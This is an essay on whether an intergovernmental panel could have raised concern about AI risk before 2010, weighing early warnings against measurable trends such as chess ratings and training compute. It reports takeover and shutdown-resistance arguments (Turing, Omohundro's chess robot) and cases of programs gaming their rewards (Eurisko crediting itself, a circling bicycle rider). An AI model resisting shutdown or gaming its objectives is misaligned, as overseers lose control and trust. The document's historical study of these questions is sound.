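# Could an intergovernmental scientific body have raised concern about AI risk before 2010?

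## What is being asked, and how can a "what if" about history be tested?

Climate change gained an official scientific panel in 1988, and governments signed a treaty on it four years later. Machine-intelligence risk, the possibility that machines at least as capable as people escape human control or cause very large harm, had no such panel before 2010, although well-known scientists had warned of it since the 1950s. An official body might have brought the concern to governments decades earlier. It might also have had little to report, because the evidence was thin, nobody had data showing a rising trend, and talk of human-level AI (a machine able to do about as well as people across most kinds of mental work) had low standing among scientists.

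### Assessments, hosts and members

A scientific assessment is an organised review of what experts know about a question, written for decision-makers. *Origin and Design*, Skodvin's history of how the climate panel came about, adopts a definition in which assessors review the state of knowledge, judge the quality of the evidence and offer findings relevant to solving the problem. An assessment differs from research, which produces new results, and from a warning by one eminent person, who has no duty to weigh the other side. Assessments date back to the nineteenth century, when vaccination was a major subject.

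Every assessment needs a host, the organisation that convenes it, pays for it and lends its name to it. The history of weather science shows how much the name can matter. From 1879 an International Meteorological Organization, run mainly by the directors of national weather services, tried to get countries to measure and exchange data in the same way. According to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), it had no official status with any government, lived on voluntary contributions and was often ignored by governments. In 1947 a convention made the organisation intergovernmental, meaning that each nation appointed an official representative. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) took over in 1951 and soon became a UN agency, which brought it money and authority its predecessor had lacked.

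People confuse "intergovernmental" with "international", even in the climate panel's own name. The members of an international assessment are scientists from several countries, while the members of an intergovernmental one are states. Scientists still do the scientific work, but states nominate them, and Skodvin points out that states may not choose mainly on merit. In the climate panel, representatives of 194 governments agree on the scope of each assessment and elect its scientific leaders, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate Change Assessments*. This gives politicians influence over the work, but it also makes the result harder to dismiss. The US Department of Energy rejected one early climate report on the ground that government officials had not prepared it.

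### The climate sequence

In October 1985 the WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a federation of academies and scientific societies, brought scientists to Villach, Austria. The scientists, who attended in a personal capacity, agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a warming greater than any in human history, and they urged policymakers to start working with them on responses. In July 1986 each organization named two experts to a small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. The WMO called for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in 1987, and in 1988 the WMO and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel published its first report in 1990, formal negotiations on a climate convention opened in early 1991, and governments signed it in Rio de Janeiro in 1992.

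The advisory group of 1986 is a useful comparison because it had the same subject as the IPCC and much the same science, but it faded. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) quotes an interview in which Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who sat on the group, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Another member had to get a private foundation to pay for its two workshops. The International Science Council, ICSU's successor, says the group served the leaders of its three host organizations more than policymakers.

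### Two answers

On one reading of this history, the host deserves much of the credit. Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental nature had educated many government officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. On this view, a host provides standing and a direct channel to ministries. Franz (1997) lends this view some support in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*. She argues that the scientists at Villach reached no significantly new conclusions about the climate, but put a new emphasis on certain facts, formed an unusually international group, and saw a new opportunity for action on environmental problems. If organisation and timing could turn old knowledge into a political issue, perhaps a host could have done something similar with the arguments about AI risk.

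The opposing view is that a host only passes on what scientists already agree on. Franz quotes Jill Jäger, who attended the Villach conference, and Tim O'Riordan, who wrote in 1996 that the conference achieved an international scientific consensus about the seriousness of the problem and that this moved the problem onto the political agenda. Consensus matters because officials who would have to pay for action can treat a panel's report of expert disagreement as a reason to wait. On this view, an AI panel would have collected the opinions of AI researchers, found most of them unworried, and officially told governments so. That could have made it harder to raise concern than if there had been no panel.

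Franz's finding weakens this second view less than it may seem to. According to Agrawala, climate scientists had converged on the prospect of warming by the early 1980s, so the Villach group had a good deal of agreement to work with, even if it added no new science. Her case suggests that the right group at the right moment can add something to existing agreement. It doesn't show whether a host can manage without agreement, and the answer to the AI question depends on that.

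### What would count as raising concern

Much of the disagreement could come from people meaning different things by "raising concern". Four steps are worth keeping apart:

1. The subject enters a mandate: a host formally asks for a study that covers it.
2. The report treats the risk as open or real, where it could have dismissed the risk or left it out.
3. Governments fund research or monitoring.
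4. Governments negotiate with one another about what to do.

Franz makes similar distinctions when she asks what it means for an issue to be "on the international agenda". An issue may be on scientists' agenda through joint research plans and conferences. It is on an international organisation's agenda once the governing board discusses it or spends money on it. UNEP did this for the ozone layer in 1975 and set up a programme in 1977. Governments' agendas are a further level. If the UN General Assembly calls for action and states do not respond, she writes, the issue is "a dead letter".

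The steps need not come in order. For climate, funding came before the mandate and was given for other reasons. Money for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme in which climate change was a low priority, paid for the measurements that revealed rising carbon dioxide. The General Assembly did not ask the WMO for a study of climate change until 1974.

Separating the steps also keeps either side from winning the argument too easily. It is easy to imagine a UN study whose mandate included a paragraph on thinking machines, but much harder to imagine states negotiating over the subject, and evidence that the first could have happened is only weak evidence for the second.

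### Disciplining the "what if"

No such panel met, so there are no records of one to check. The historian E. H. Carr thought questions of this kind were entertaining "parlour games". In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) summarizes the complaint that people pick the turning point arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and arrive at the conclusion they wanted. The last problem applies here, because anyone who wants governments to act on AI today has a reason to believe that an earlier panel would have worked.

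Still, nobody can talk about causes without counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had some past event been different. Saying that the IPCC helped bring about the 1992 treaty implies that without the IPCC the treaty would probably have come later, been weaker, or not come at all. Richard Ned Lebow's *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ in degree. Both depend on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence.

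The climate case cannot settle the question alone, for a reason Fearon (1991) gives in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*. Statisticians count "degrees of freedom", which is the number of cases, minus the number of possible causes, minus one. Climate is one case. If the host is the only possible cause, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Adding scientific agreement and a measured trend as possible causes lowers it to −3. When the result is negative, the cases alone cannot show which cause mattered. Fearon sees only two options when experiments are impossible. An analyst can find other real cases, including some where the suspected cause is missing, or imagine the same case without it. Researchers with two to fifteen cases tend to do both, using each method to support the other.

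The usual starting point for testing imagined cases is the six criteria that Tetlock and Belkin proposed in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) and that Levy later reworked. Several of them matter for the AI question.

The analyst has to name the exact change to history. Levy's example is the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. "Had he lived" might mean that the gunman missed, that he missed and killed the archduke's wife, or that nobody tried, and Austria-Hungary might have responded differently to each. "Had there been an AI panel" is just as vague. It could mean six advisers without a budget, a body of member states with a secretariat, or a study of automation and jobs with one chapter on loss of control.

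The change should also be small, and plausible at the time. A few disputed ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore US president in 2001, so asking what he would have done about Iraq requires little rewriting of history. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 requires so much rewriting that nobody can trace what else would have changed. By Levy's test, imagining that leaders took an option they passed over is a small change if they missed it by accident, for example because a message went astray. It is a large change if they ignored it because they thought that the costs would exceed the benefits, or that it would hurt them politically. For AI, it therefore matters a lot why no intergovernmental body raised concern. A panel is easier to imagine if nobody happened to propose one than if every ministry would have found the idea absurd.

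A related requirement is what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability, meaning that the imagined change must be able to coexist with the facts that the rest of the argument relies on. The standard example of a violation comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who asked how the American economy would have grown without railroads and supposed that the motor car would have arrived to fill the gap. Jon Elster objected that the technology behind the car would have made railroads possible too. We would make the same mistake if we imagined a UN agency convening an AI panel in 1973 because leading researchers had become alarmed. That assumes the agreement whose absence was the whole difficulty, so the resulting concern can't be credited to the panel. A fairer supposition is that a delegate gets the item into a resolution for ordinary diplomatic reasons, while the researchers' views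 stay the same.

Under Fearon's approach, a critic cannot simply object that the panel "could not have happened", but has to say what else would have been different and how that would have altered the result. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that even a far-fetched change can reveal a cause. He still prefers small changes as a working rule, partly because there is nothing to compare far-fetched worlds with, and partly because small changes show that history could have gone differently. Both reasons apply here because the question is what a panel could have done.

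The link between the change and its supposed effect must also rest on a general claim that holds somewhere in the real world, not on a principle made up for the occasion. The claim that officials take an assessment more seriously when their own government helped to commission it qualifies, because anyone can check it against ozone or climate. Levy wants analysts to use a real case when one closely resembles the imagined one. The WMO set up expert panels on climate in 1974 and 1975, more than a decade before the IPCC, but treaty talks did not open until 1991, so anyone who thinks a panel's existence is enough to prompt action has to explain that gap.

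Each uncertain step also makes the whole chain less likely. If each of the four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. At 80 percent a step, it would be about 41 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why readers should be suspicious of a confidently told story that runs from a 1973 mandate to a treaty, even when each step sounds reasonable.

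History may also follow much the same course even if one event is changed. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, compared the attack on the American base at Pleiku, which many blame for the escalation in Vietnam, to a streetcar, because if you miss one, another comes along. Without the IPCC, some other body might have done its job within a few years. Similarly, an AI panel founded when hopes for AI were high might have lost its budget in the next AI winter, when funding and belief in AI fell sharply.

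These criteria don't produce certainty. Lebow, using much the same ones, concludes that without the archduke's murder there would almost certainly have been no First World War, since by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany onto the defensive. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen that coming and fought sooner. He suggests that the best anyone can do is compare the competing stories and ask which violates fewer of the criteria.

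Levy reports good evidence of hindsight bias, in which people who know how events turned out overestimate how likely that outcome was beforehand. Readers who have watched AI systems prove famous theorems will be inclined to find the old warnings obvious and the lack of a panel a blunder. The fair test is what an official could have learned in the year in question, and from whom.

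## What warnings about machine intelligence existed before 2010, and what evidence stood behind them?

Before 2010, the material on machine-intelligence risk was limited to two radio talks, some lectures and magazine articles, a few book chapters and, towards the end of the period, a handful of academic papers. Several of the writers were famous, but their warnings relied mostly on reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

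### From Turing to Minsky

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out what a general-purpose computer could do before anyone had built one, warned about machine intelligence twice in 1951. His fuller argument was *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He had no learning machine to offer as evidence, and argued from the assumption that a machine could learn from experience and be educated by people. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another. Turing concluded that they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In the other talk, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought people might keep the machines subservient that way and still feel humbled as a species.

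Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew his evidence from checkers programs developed at IBM. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat the person who had written them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used this to argue against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its maker has put into it, and that people can therefore always control it.

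Wiener also warned that people might understand everything a machine does, but too late to act, like a driver whose car hits the wall before he can brake. If they can't step in once the machine is running, they have to get its purpose right beforehand, and the purpose they give it may only imitate the one they have in mind. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it to maximize output and goes bankrupt with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. His graver example was a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points at the cost of national survival.

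I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, listed the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome. His better-known 1965 paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, one at a meeting of electrical engineers, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

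The argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. If the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 and there is no intelligence explosion. Later advocates accepted this point. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that better AI speeds up AI research, but that the easiest improvements run out. They thought the rate of improvement would probably be high, but conceded that it was hard to estimate.

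An official reading Good's paper in 1965 might not have taken it as a warning. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and the danger appears only in a proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat found a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good had submitted the note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out there.

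Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, was the most prominent AI researcher to put such worries in print. In an epilogue to *True Names*, a novel by Vernor Vinge, Minsky (1984) expected people to stop writing detailed programs and instead tell computers what they wanted. He argued that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we risk learning too late that it misread our goals. He added that people are poor judges of their own wishes. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs that increase their own power by learning, because a slight accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. He illustrated these risks with several science-fiction novels and with the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", two stories that Wiener had used 24 years earlier.

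### From Vinge to Yudkowsky

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, presented *Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that year. Citing the steady growth of computing power, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that nobody could confine such a machine, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, each hour for them would give it more than a century to plan. He also thought that building in strict rules would not help, since they would make the machine less able and competitors would prefer an unrestricted version. Because of this competition, he believed that even governments in deadly fear of the technology could not stop it. A panel relying on his argument would therefore have had to tell governments that they could not prevent the danger. Vinge admitted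 that he had only analogies for what would happen afterwards.

In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried less about a machine seizing power than about people drifting into dependence. He quoted a passage arguing that as society becomes more complex, people will let machines make more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and only then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He also cited an analogy from the roboticist Hans Moravec. After a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, and superior robots might do the same to humans in a free market. Joy's own contribution was to point out that a robot able to reproduce can become many,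 whereas a bomb goes off only once.

Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. The introduction to Kurzweil (2000), a published reply to Joy, attributed the attention his warnings received to his credibility, since the warnings were not entirely new. This gives some support to the view that an old argument can get more attention when it comes from someone with standing.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom ranked ways in which humanity could die out by his own rough estimate of their probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody turns off. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom had no experiment to cite for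 this risk, but he had one for the next entry, a genetically engineered germ. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had worked on machine learning, gave the most carefully reasoned of the warnings at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Such a system has reason to improve its own software, because it benefits from the improvement from then on. Before changing itself, it needs to know exactly what its goals are, or it may damage them by accident.

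A self-improving system also has reason to be consistent in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and if each move costs $10, they will lose $30 on every circuit. According to the expected utility theorem, a result in economics, an agent can avoid this kind of loss only if it acts as though it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to move towards behaving this way.

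He then considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Changing its goal to checkers would lead to fewer games of chess, so it will resist the change. If it expects to play a thousand more games while it is on and none once it is off, preventing the switch-off serves its goal better. More matter and energy would let it play more chess, and nothing in its goal counts against harming people to get them.

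*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a serious objection to this. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so the program cannot find a strategy in the outside world. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but the objection doesn't cover programs whose space of moves is wider than their designers think, and programmers had already seen such cases.

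Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, combined these ideas in 2008 in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that people picture an AI as a kind of human, but that the range of possible minds is vast and most of them would share none of our values. He compared sudden self-improvement to a nuclear pile. If each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, the reaction dies away. If it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows. The change at the threshold is abrupt, even though the engineers add uranium gradually. He suggested that an AI's ability to improve itself might have a similar threshold, but he had no way to say where it was.

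Yudkowsky also retold a story about a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report.

### Programs that earned their score the wrong way

One better-documented case was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the early 1980s. It invented rules of thumb, tried them out, and gave each a "worth" score according to how useful it had been. One new rule quickly reached nearly the top score. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, explains that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules could rewrite any part of the program, including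 any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually protected a small core of code from changes.

In 2008, Omohundro warned about a hypothetical chess robot that increases its win counter instead of playing. Lenat's program Eurisko had done something very similar a quarter of a century earlier. Lenat also described nights when Eurisko changed its rules to value avoiding errors as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. This doesn't fit well with Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would protect themselves, though he could answer that a more capable system would have foreseen the result and left its goals alone.

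The best experiment for a panel came from Copenhagen. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated rider by trial and error to balance and reach a distant goal. The rider would very rarely reach the goal by luck, so they gave it small rewards for getting closer. At first there was no penalty for moving away, and the rider learned to circle near the start at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward is one point per metre, a lap that takes the rider 40 metres nearer and then 40 metres back earns 40 points, and the rider can repeat it indefinitely.

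Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general cure in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every situation s a fixed score Φ(s), and pay a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, a rider who comes back to the same spot has gained and lost equal amounts, so circling earns nothing. They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best, and that no other form is safe in every setting. They also passed on the case of a simulated soccer player that earned points for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it, vibrating, to touch it as often as possible. A mistake in setting a goal had thus become a mathematical problem with a solution. The solution covers only the bonuses, however. If the main reward is wrong, the theorem preserves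 the mistake faithfully.

Programs that evolve designs by mutation and selection produced more such cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts, several of them from the 1990s. In 1994, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved tall bodies that moved quickly by falling over. Sims changed the test to prevent this. In a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas, programs played one another at a variant of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program won by placing moves extremely far away, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash as they tried to represent the enormous board.

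Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex reported a stranger case in 2002. They ran a search for an electronic circuit that oscillates regularly, and it found one that worked as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. These last two cases bear on the objection about search spaces, because the designers thought they had fixed the space of solutions, but it included their opponents' memory and the radio signals in the laboratory. Neither program had any model of the outside world, so the cases don't show a machine planning an escape. They do show that whether a program's goals "only apply inside the game" depends on the engineer's care as well as on the program.

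### How the warnings and the observations grade

A scientific assessment should rely on peer-reviewed sources, with results that other people can repeat and that separate groups have reached. Ideally, there should also be a quantity to estimate. The warnings about machine intelligence before 2010 do badly on most of these criteria.

| Warning | Author's main field | Where it appeared | Observations behind it |
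|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Mathematics, computing | BBC radio | None |
| Wiener, 1960 | Mathematics | *Science* | Checkers programs that beat their programmer |
| Good, 1965 | Statistics | Book series on computing | None of a self-improving machine |
| Minsky, 1984 | AI | Epilogue to a novel | None |
| Vinge, 1993 | Mathematics, fiction | NASA-sponsored symposium | Growth in computing power |
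| Joy, 2000 | Computer design | *Wired* | Side effects of antibiotics and DDT |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Philosophy | Academic journal | None for AI |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Mathematics, machine learning | Conference on general AI | None of a machine |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Self-taught, AI theory | Academic book | The tank story |

Of the people who gave these warnings, only Minsky had spent a career in AI. Omohundro had done research in machine learning, Good had evaluated an early neural network for IBM, and Turing had thought about learning machines before the field had a name. The others came from outside the field. That doesn't make them wrong, but an official could easily have asked why the specialists were not complaining.

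Bostrom's paper went through peer review, but *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) dates the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence to 2013. Eden, who co-edited that collection, recalls that when his group began in 2009 it had trouble establishing exactly what the arguments were.

The authors were also not independent of one another. Turing and Good had talked about intelligent machines during the war. Vinge built on Good's work, and Minsky's warning was published with Vinge's novel. Bostrom co-edited the book that carried Yudkowsky's chapter. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with additions to his argument, and Shulman co-wrote the 2010 summary with Yudkowsky. Bostrom wrote three of the six works that the summary recommends to newcomers. A careful reviewer would therefore count perhaps three or four separate sources behind the nine warnings made over six decades.

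The evidence from the observed cases is somewhat stronger. They come from unconnected laboratories in California, Texas, Denmark and England that used quite different methods, and anyone with a computer could rerun the bicycle experiment. Eurisko is the weak case. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that Lenat's account of AM, Eurisko's predecessor, did not describe the program well enough for others to rebuild it.

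Lehman and colleagues collected memorable stories, but nobody had counted how many programs did what their designers intended. Researchers usually treated an odd result as a bug, fixed it and published the version that worked, so the cases circulated informally among researchers until 2018. A panel could have gathered them much earlier by sending out a questionnaire. It would have learned that programs fairly often met a goal as written but not as intended, though not that this grows worse as programs become more capable, which nobody had measured. No program had caused serious harm either.

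The same gap appears with every number a panel might want. Good needed to know how much each round of redesign would improve a machine, Yudkowsky where the threshold lay, and Vinge how much computing power a brain has. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were a thousand times less powerful than the brain, while others thought they might be ten billion times less powerful.

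### Does an argument count as evidence?

Advocates could reasonably reply that nobody can observe a machine that does not exist yet, and that with some dangers the first observation comes too late. If each step of an argument is sound, its conclusion is worth knowing even without an experiment. Official assessors don't disagree in principle. In 2010 the IPCC told its authors to consider theory and expert judgement, along with data and models, when judging how much evidence supports a finding.

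Bostrom's example of the first man-made existential risk shows that there can be strong evidence about a device before anyone has used it. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen could release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater even under assumptions that favored ignition. This was excellent evidence because the physicists had a tested theory and measured values to put into it. The AI arguments had no equivalent, so they could show that something might happen but not how likely it was.

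In *AI prediction case study 5* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguish two versions of Omohundro's claim. They consider it nearly certain that a goal-seeking AI could develop the drives he described, since each step improves its performance on the goal it already has. They find that the stronger claim, that such an AI very probably would develop them, depends on extra assumptions.

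The expected utility theorem shows that an inconsistent agent can lose money, but not that it will become consistent. People are inconsistent, yet they seldom go bankrupt by falling for the same trick repeatedly. An agent might also judge that becoming a strict maximiser would destroy things it values and cannot put into a formula. We also learn little from calling an AI a maximiser, because any series of decisions maximises some utility function if the function is complicated enough. A robot that lets people switch it off maximises one that rewards being switched off. Omohundro's conclusions therefore depend on AIs having fairly simple goals that leave out most of what people care about, which in 2008 was a plausible guess about future engineering.

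Armstrong and his co-authors also give the advocates some credit for finding flaws in every easy solution that critics proposed. They don't call this proof, and it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem with a hypothetical machine can be hard to solve even if no one ever builds the machine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, later researchers at the Singularity Institute's successor, accepted the general verdict. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they called the arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical" and set out to put them into mathematics.

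Some of the missing evidence could have been gathered before 2010, though. A researcher can test whether a simple learning program avoids being switched off by using a toy world of a few dozen squares, one of which sometimes halts the program, and a button that disables that square. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built such a world for *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017. The basic learning methods dated from the late 1980s, and a 1990s desktop computer could have run them on a problem that small. A panel would have learned little from the result about far more capable machines, but it would have had a test of one step of the argument that other laboratories could repeat. No host had ever paid anyone to try this.

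## Was there a trend that anyone could have measured?

In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, began measuring the carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, with money from the International Geophysical Year. The level varies with the seasons, but the yearly average kept rising, from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to about 354 in 1990. Without that money, according to the American Institute of Physics, the warning might have come a decade or more later. In 1967 the WMO and ICSU set up a worldwide programme to improve weather forecasts, and its organisers, who knew about the rise, decided to study climate as well.

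People who disagreed about global warming could still agree on this number. Other laboratories could check it, and Keeling kept measuring at the same place in the same way, so a change in the record meant a change in the air. Physics linked the number to harm. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the ground gives off, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. Each doubling adds about the same warming, so the rise between 1959 and 1990 would eventually produce

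3 × log₂(354 ÷ 316) ≈ 3 × 0.16 ≈ 0.5°C,

or somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75°C. An official could do this sum on a pocket calculator and then ask what another 50 years would add.

AI researchers had numbers too. Chess programs had ratings, speech recognisers had error rates, and everyone knew that computers were getting faster. It was hard to use any of these to estimate the chance of machines escaping human control.

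### Chess and speech

Chess came closest to having an agreed scale. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, and a player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 76 percent. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that the best programs had improved fairly smoothly for four decades, by around 50 Elo points a year. Faster hardware seems to account for about half of that gain, though the estimates are noisy.

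A panel in 1990 could have predicted, to within about three years, when a computer would beat the world chess champion. The best programs were rated around 2,000 points in 1980, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, reached 2,800 in 1990. If programs gained 50 points a year from 1980, they would close that 800-point gap in 1996. At 40 points a year, a rate that L. Stephen Coles calculated from the record since 1960, they would close it in 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, by 3½ games to 2½.

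There was at least one trend in AI that anyone could measure, and it would have produced a good forecast, but only about chess. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, cites the view that computer scientists had thought chess a good measure of artificial intelligence. But Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could not have played checkers without a new program.

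A panel tracking Go would have expected machines to need far longer than a panel tracking chess would have. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one "stone" a year for three decades, a stone being the unit of advantage given to a weaker player at the start. Progress was uneven. In one contest against strong young players, the smallest advantage with which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and over another three years it did not change. The panels would have had no theory to determine which game was the better guide to human-level AI.

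Even the chess record was less steady than Keeling's. Much of it comes from rating lists that enthusiasts compiled by making programs play one another. In 2008 the keepers of a Swedish list moved to faster computers with more processors, and the average rating jumped by 120 points. A strong new program joined the list at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in the top rating came from better software.

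Speech recognition had a natural measure, the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. IBM's system had a word error rate of about 43 percent on recorded telephone conversations in 1995 and about 15 percent in 2004. Whether progress was slowing depends on how one measures it. The gains in percentage points had to shrink, because an error rate can't fall below zero. But the rate was halving about every six years and could continue to do so. Grace argues that, in general, progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on another. Going from 90 to 91 percent accuracy arguably makes translation software more useful by a larger amount than going from 30 to 31 percent.

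She also warns that easily measured abilities may improve faster than vague ones, especially when researchers use the measure to guide their work. A panel that relied on competitions would therefore tend to overestimate progress in the abilities it cared about.

### Computing power and the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to avoid the narrowness of single-task measures by comparing computers with the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec judged that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of the retina, the part of the eye that processes images. He took the brain to be about 10,000 times larger, so matching it would require about 10 trillion calculations a second. He then plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought since 1900 and concluded that a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by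 about 2030.

Ten years later Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 trillion calculations a second. Kurzweil, in 1999, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 20,000 trillion. That is 2,000 times Moravec's first figure, or about 11 doublings. The trend in computing power was solid enough, but the date when computers would match the brain depended on which estimate was used. If computing power doubles every 20 months, the choice between Moravec's first figure and Kurzweil's moves the date by 18 years. The participants in the workshop Vinge described disagreed by a factor of ten million, which moves it by 39 years.

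Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, have another objection to arguments of the form "Moore's law hence AI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They argue that reaching a level of computing power produces AI only if no new ideas are needed, and that people who made the argument often skipped the step of showing this. They accept that Moore's law itself is robust, since it seems to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

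In hindsight, the charts were a better guide than this objection suggests. Computing power turned out to matter enormously, and in 2026 Moravec's window of 2010 to 2030 looks like a good guess. But an official in 1990 would have had to take the importance of computing power on trust, because nobody could yet show that more of it would make machines generally more capable.

### Training compute

The most useful series would have been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while a program learns, but nobody assembled one at the time. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated training compute for 123 notable systems published since 1952. Their trend for the years before 2010 uses only 19 systems and runs from about 30,000 operations to about 200 trillion. Their main fit gives a doubling time of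 21.3 months, with a range of 17 to 29. An earlier estimate by OpenAI researchers, who added ten older papers to an existing dataset, was about two years.

They gathered the data from old papers, literature reviews, histories and lists of highly cited work. To qualify, a system had to learn, report experimental results, improve on what came before, and show some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. When a paper did not give the compute, they estimated it, for instance from the operations in one pass through the network or from the hours of processor time. They counted only the final training run, because researchers seldom report the trial runs. They assumed that each estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, but an error that size matters little in a series that grows more than a billionfold. They warn that the dataset is biased and probably contains mistakes.

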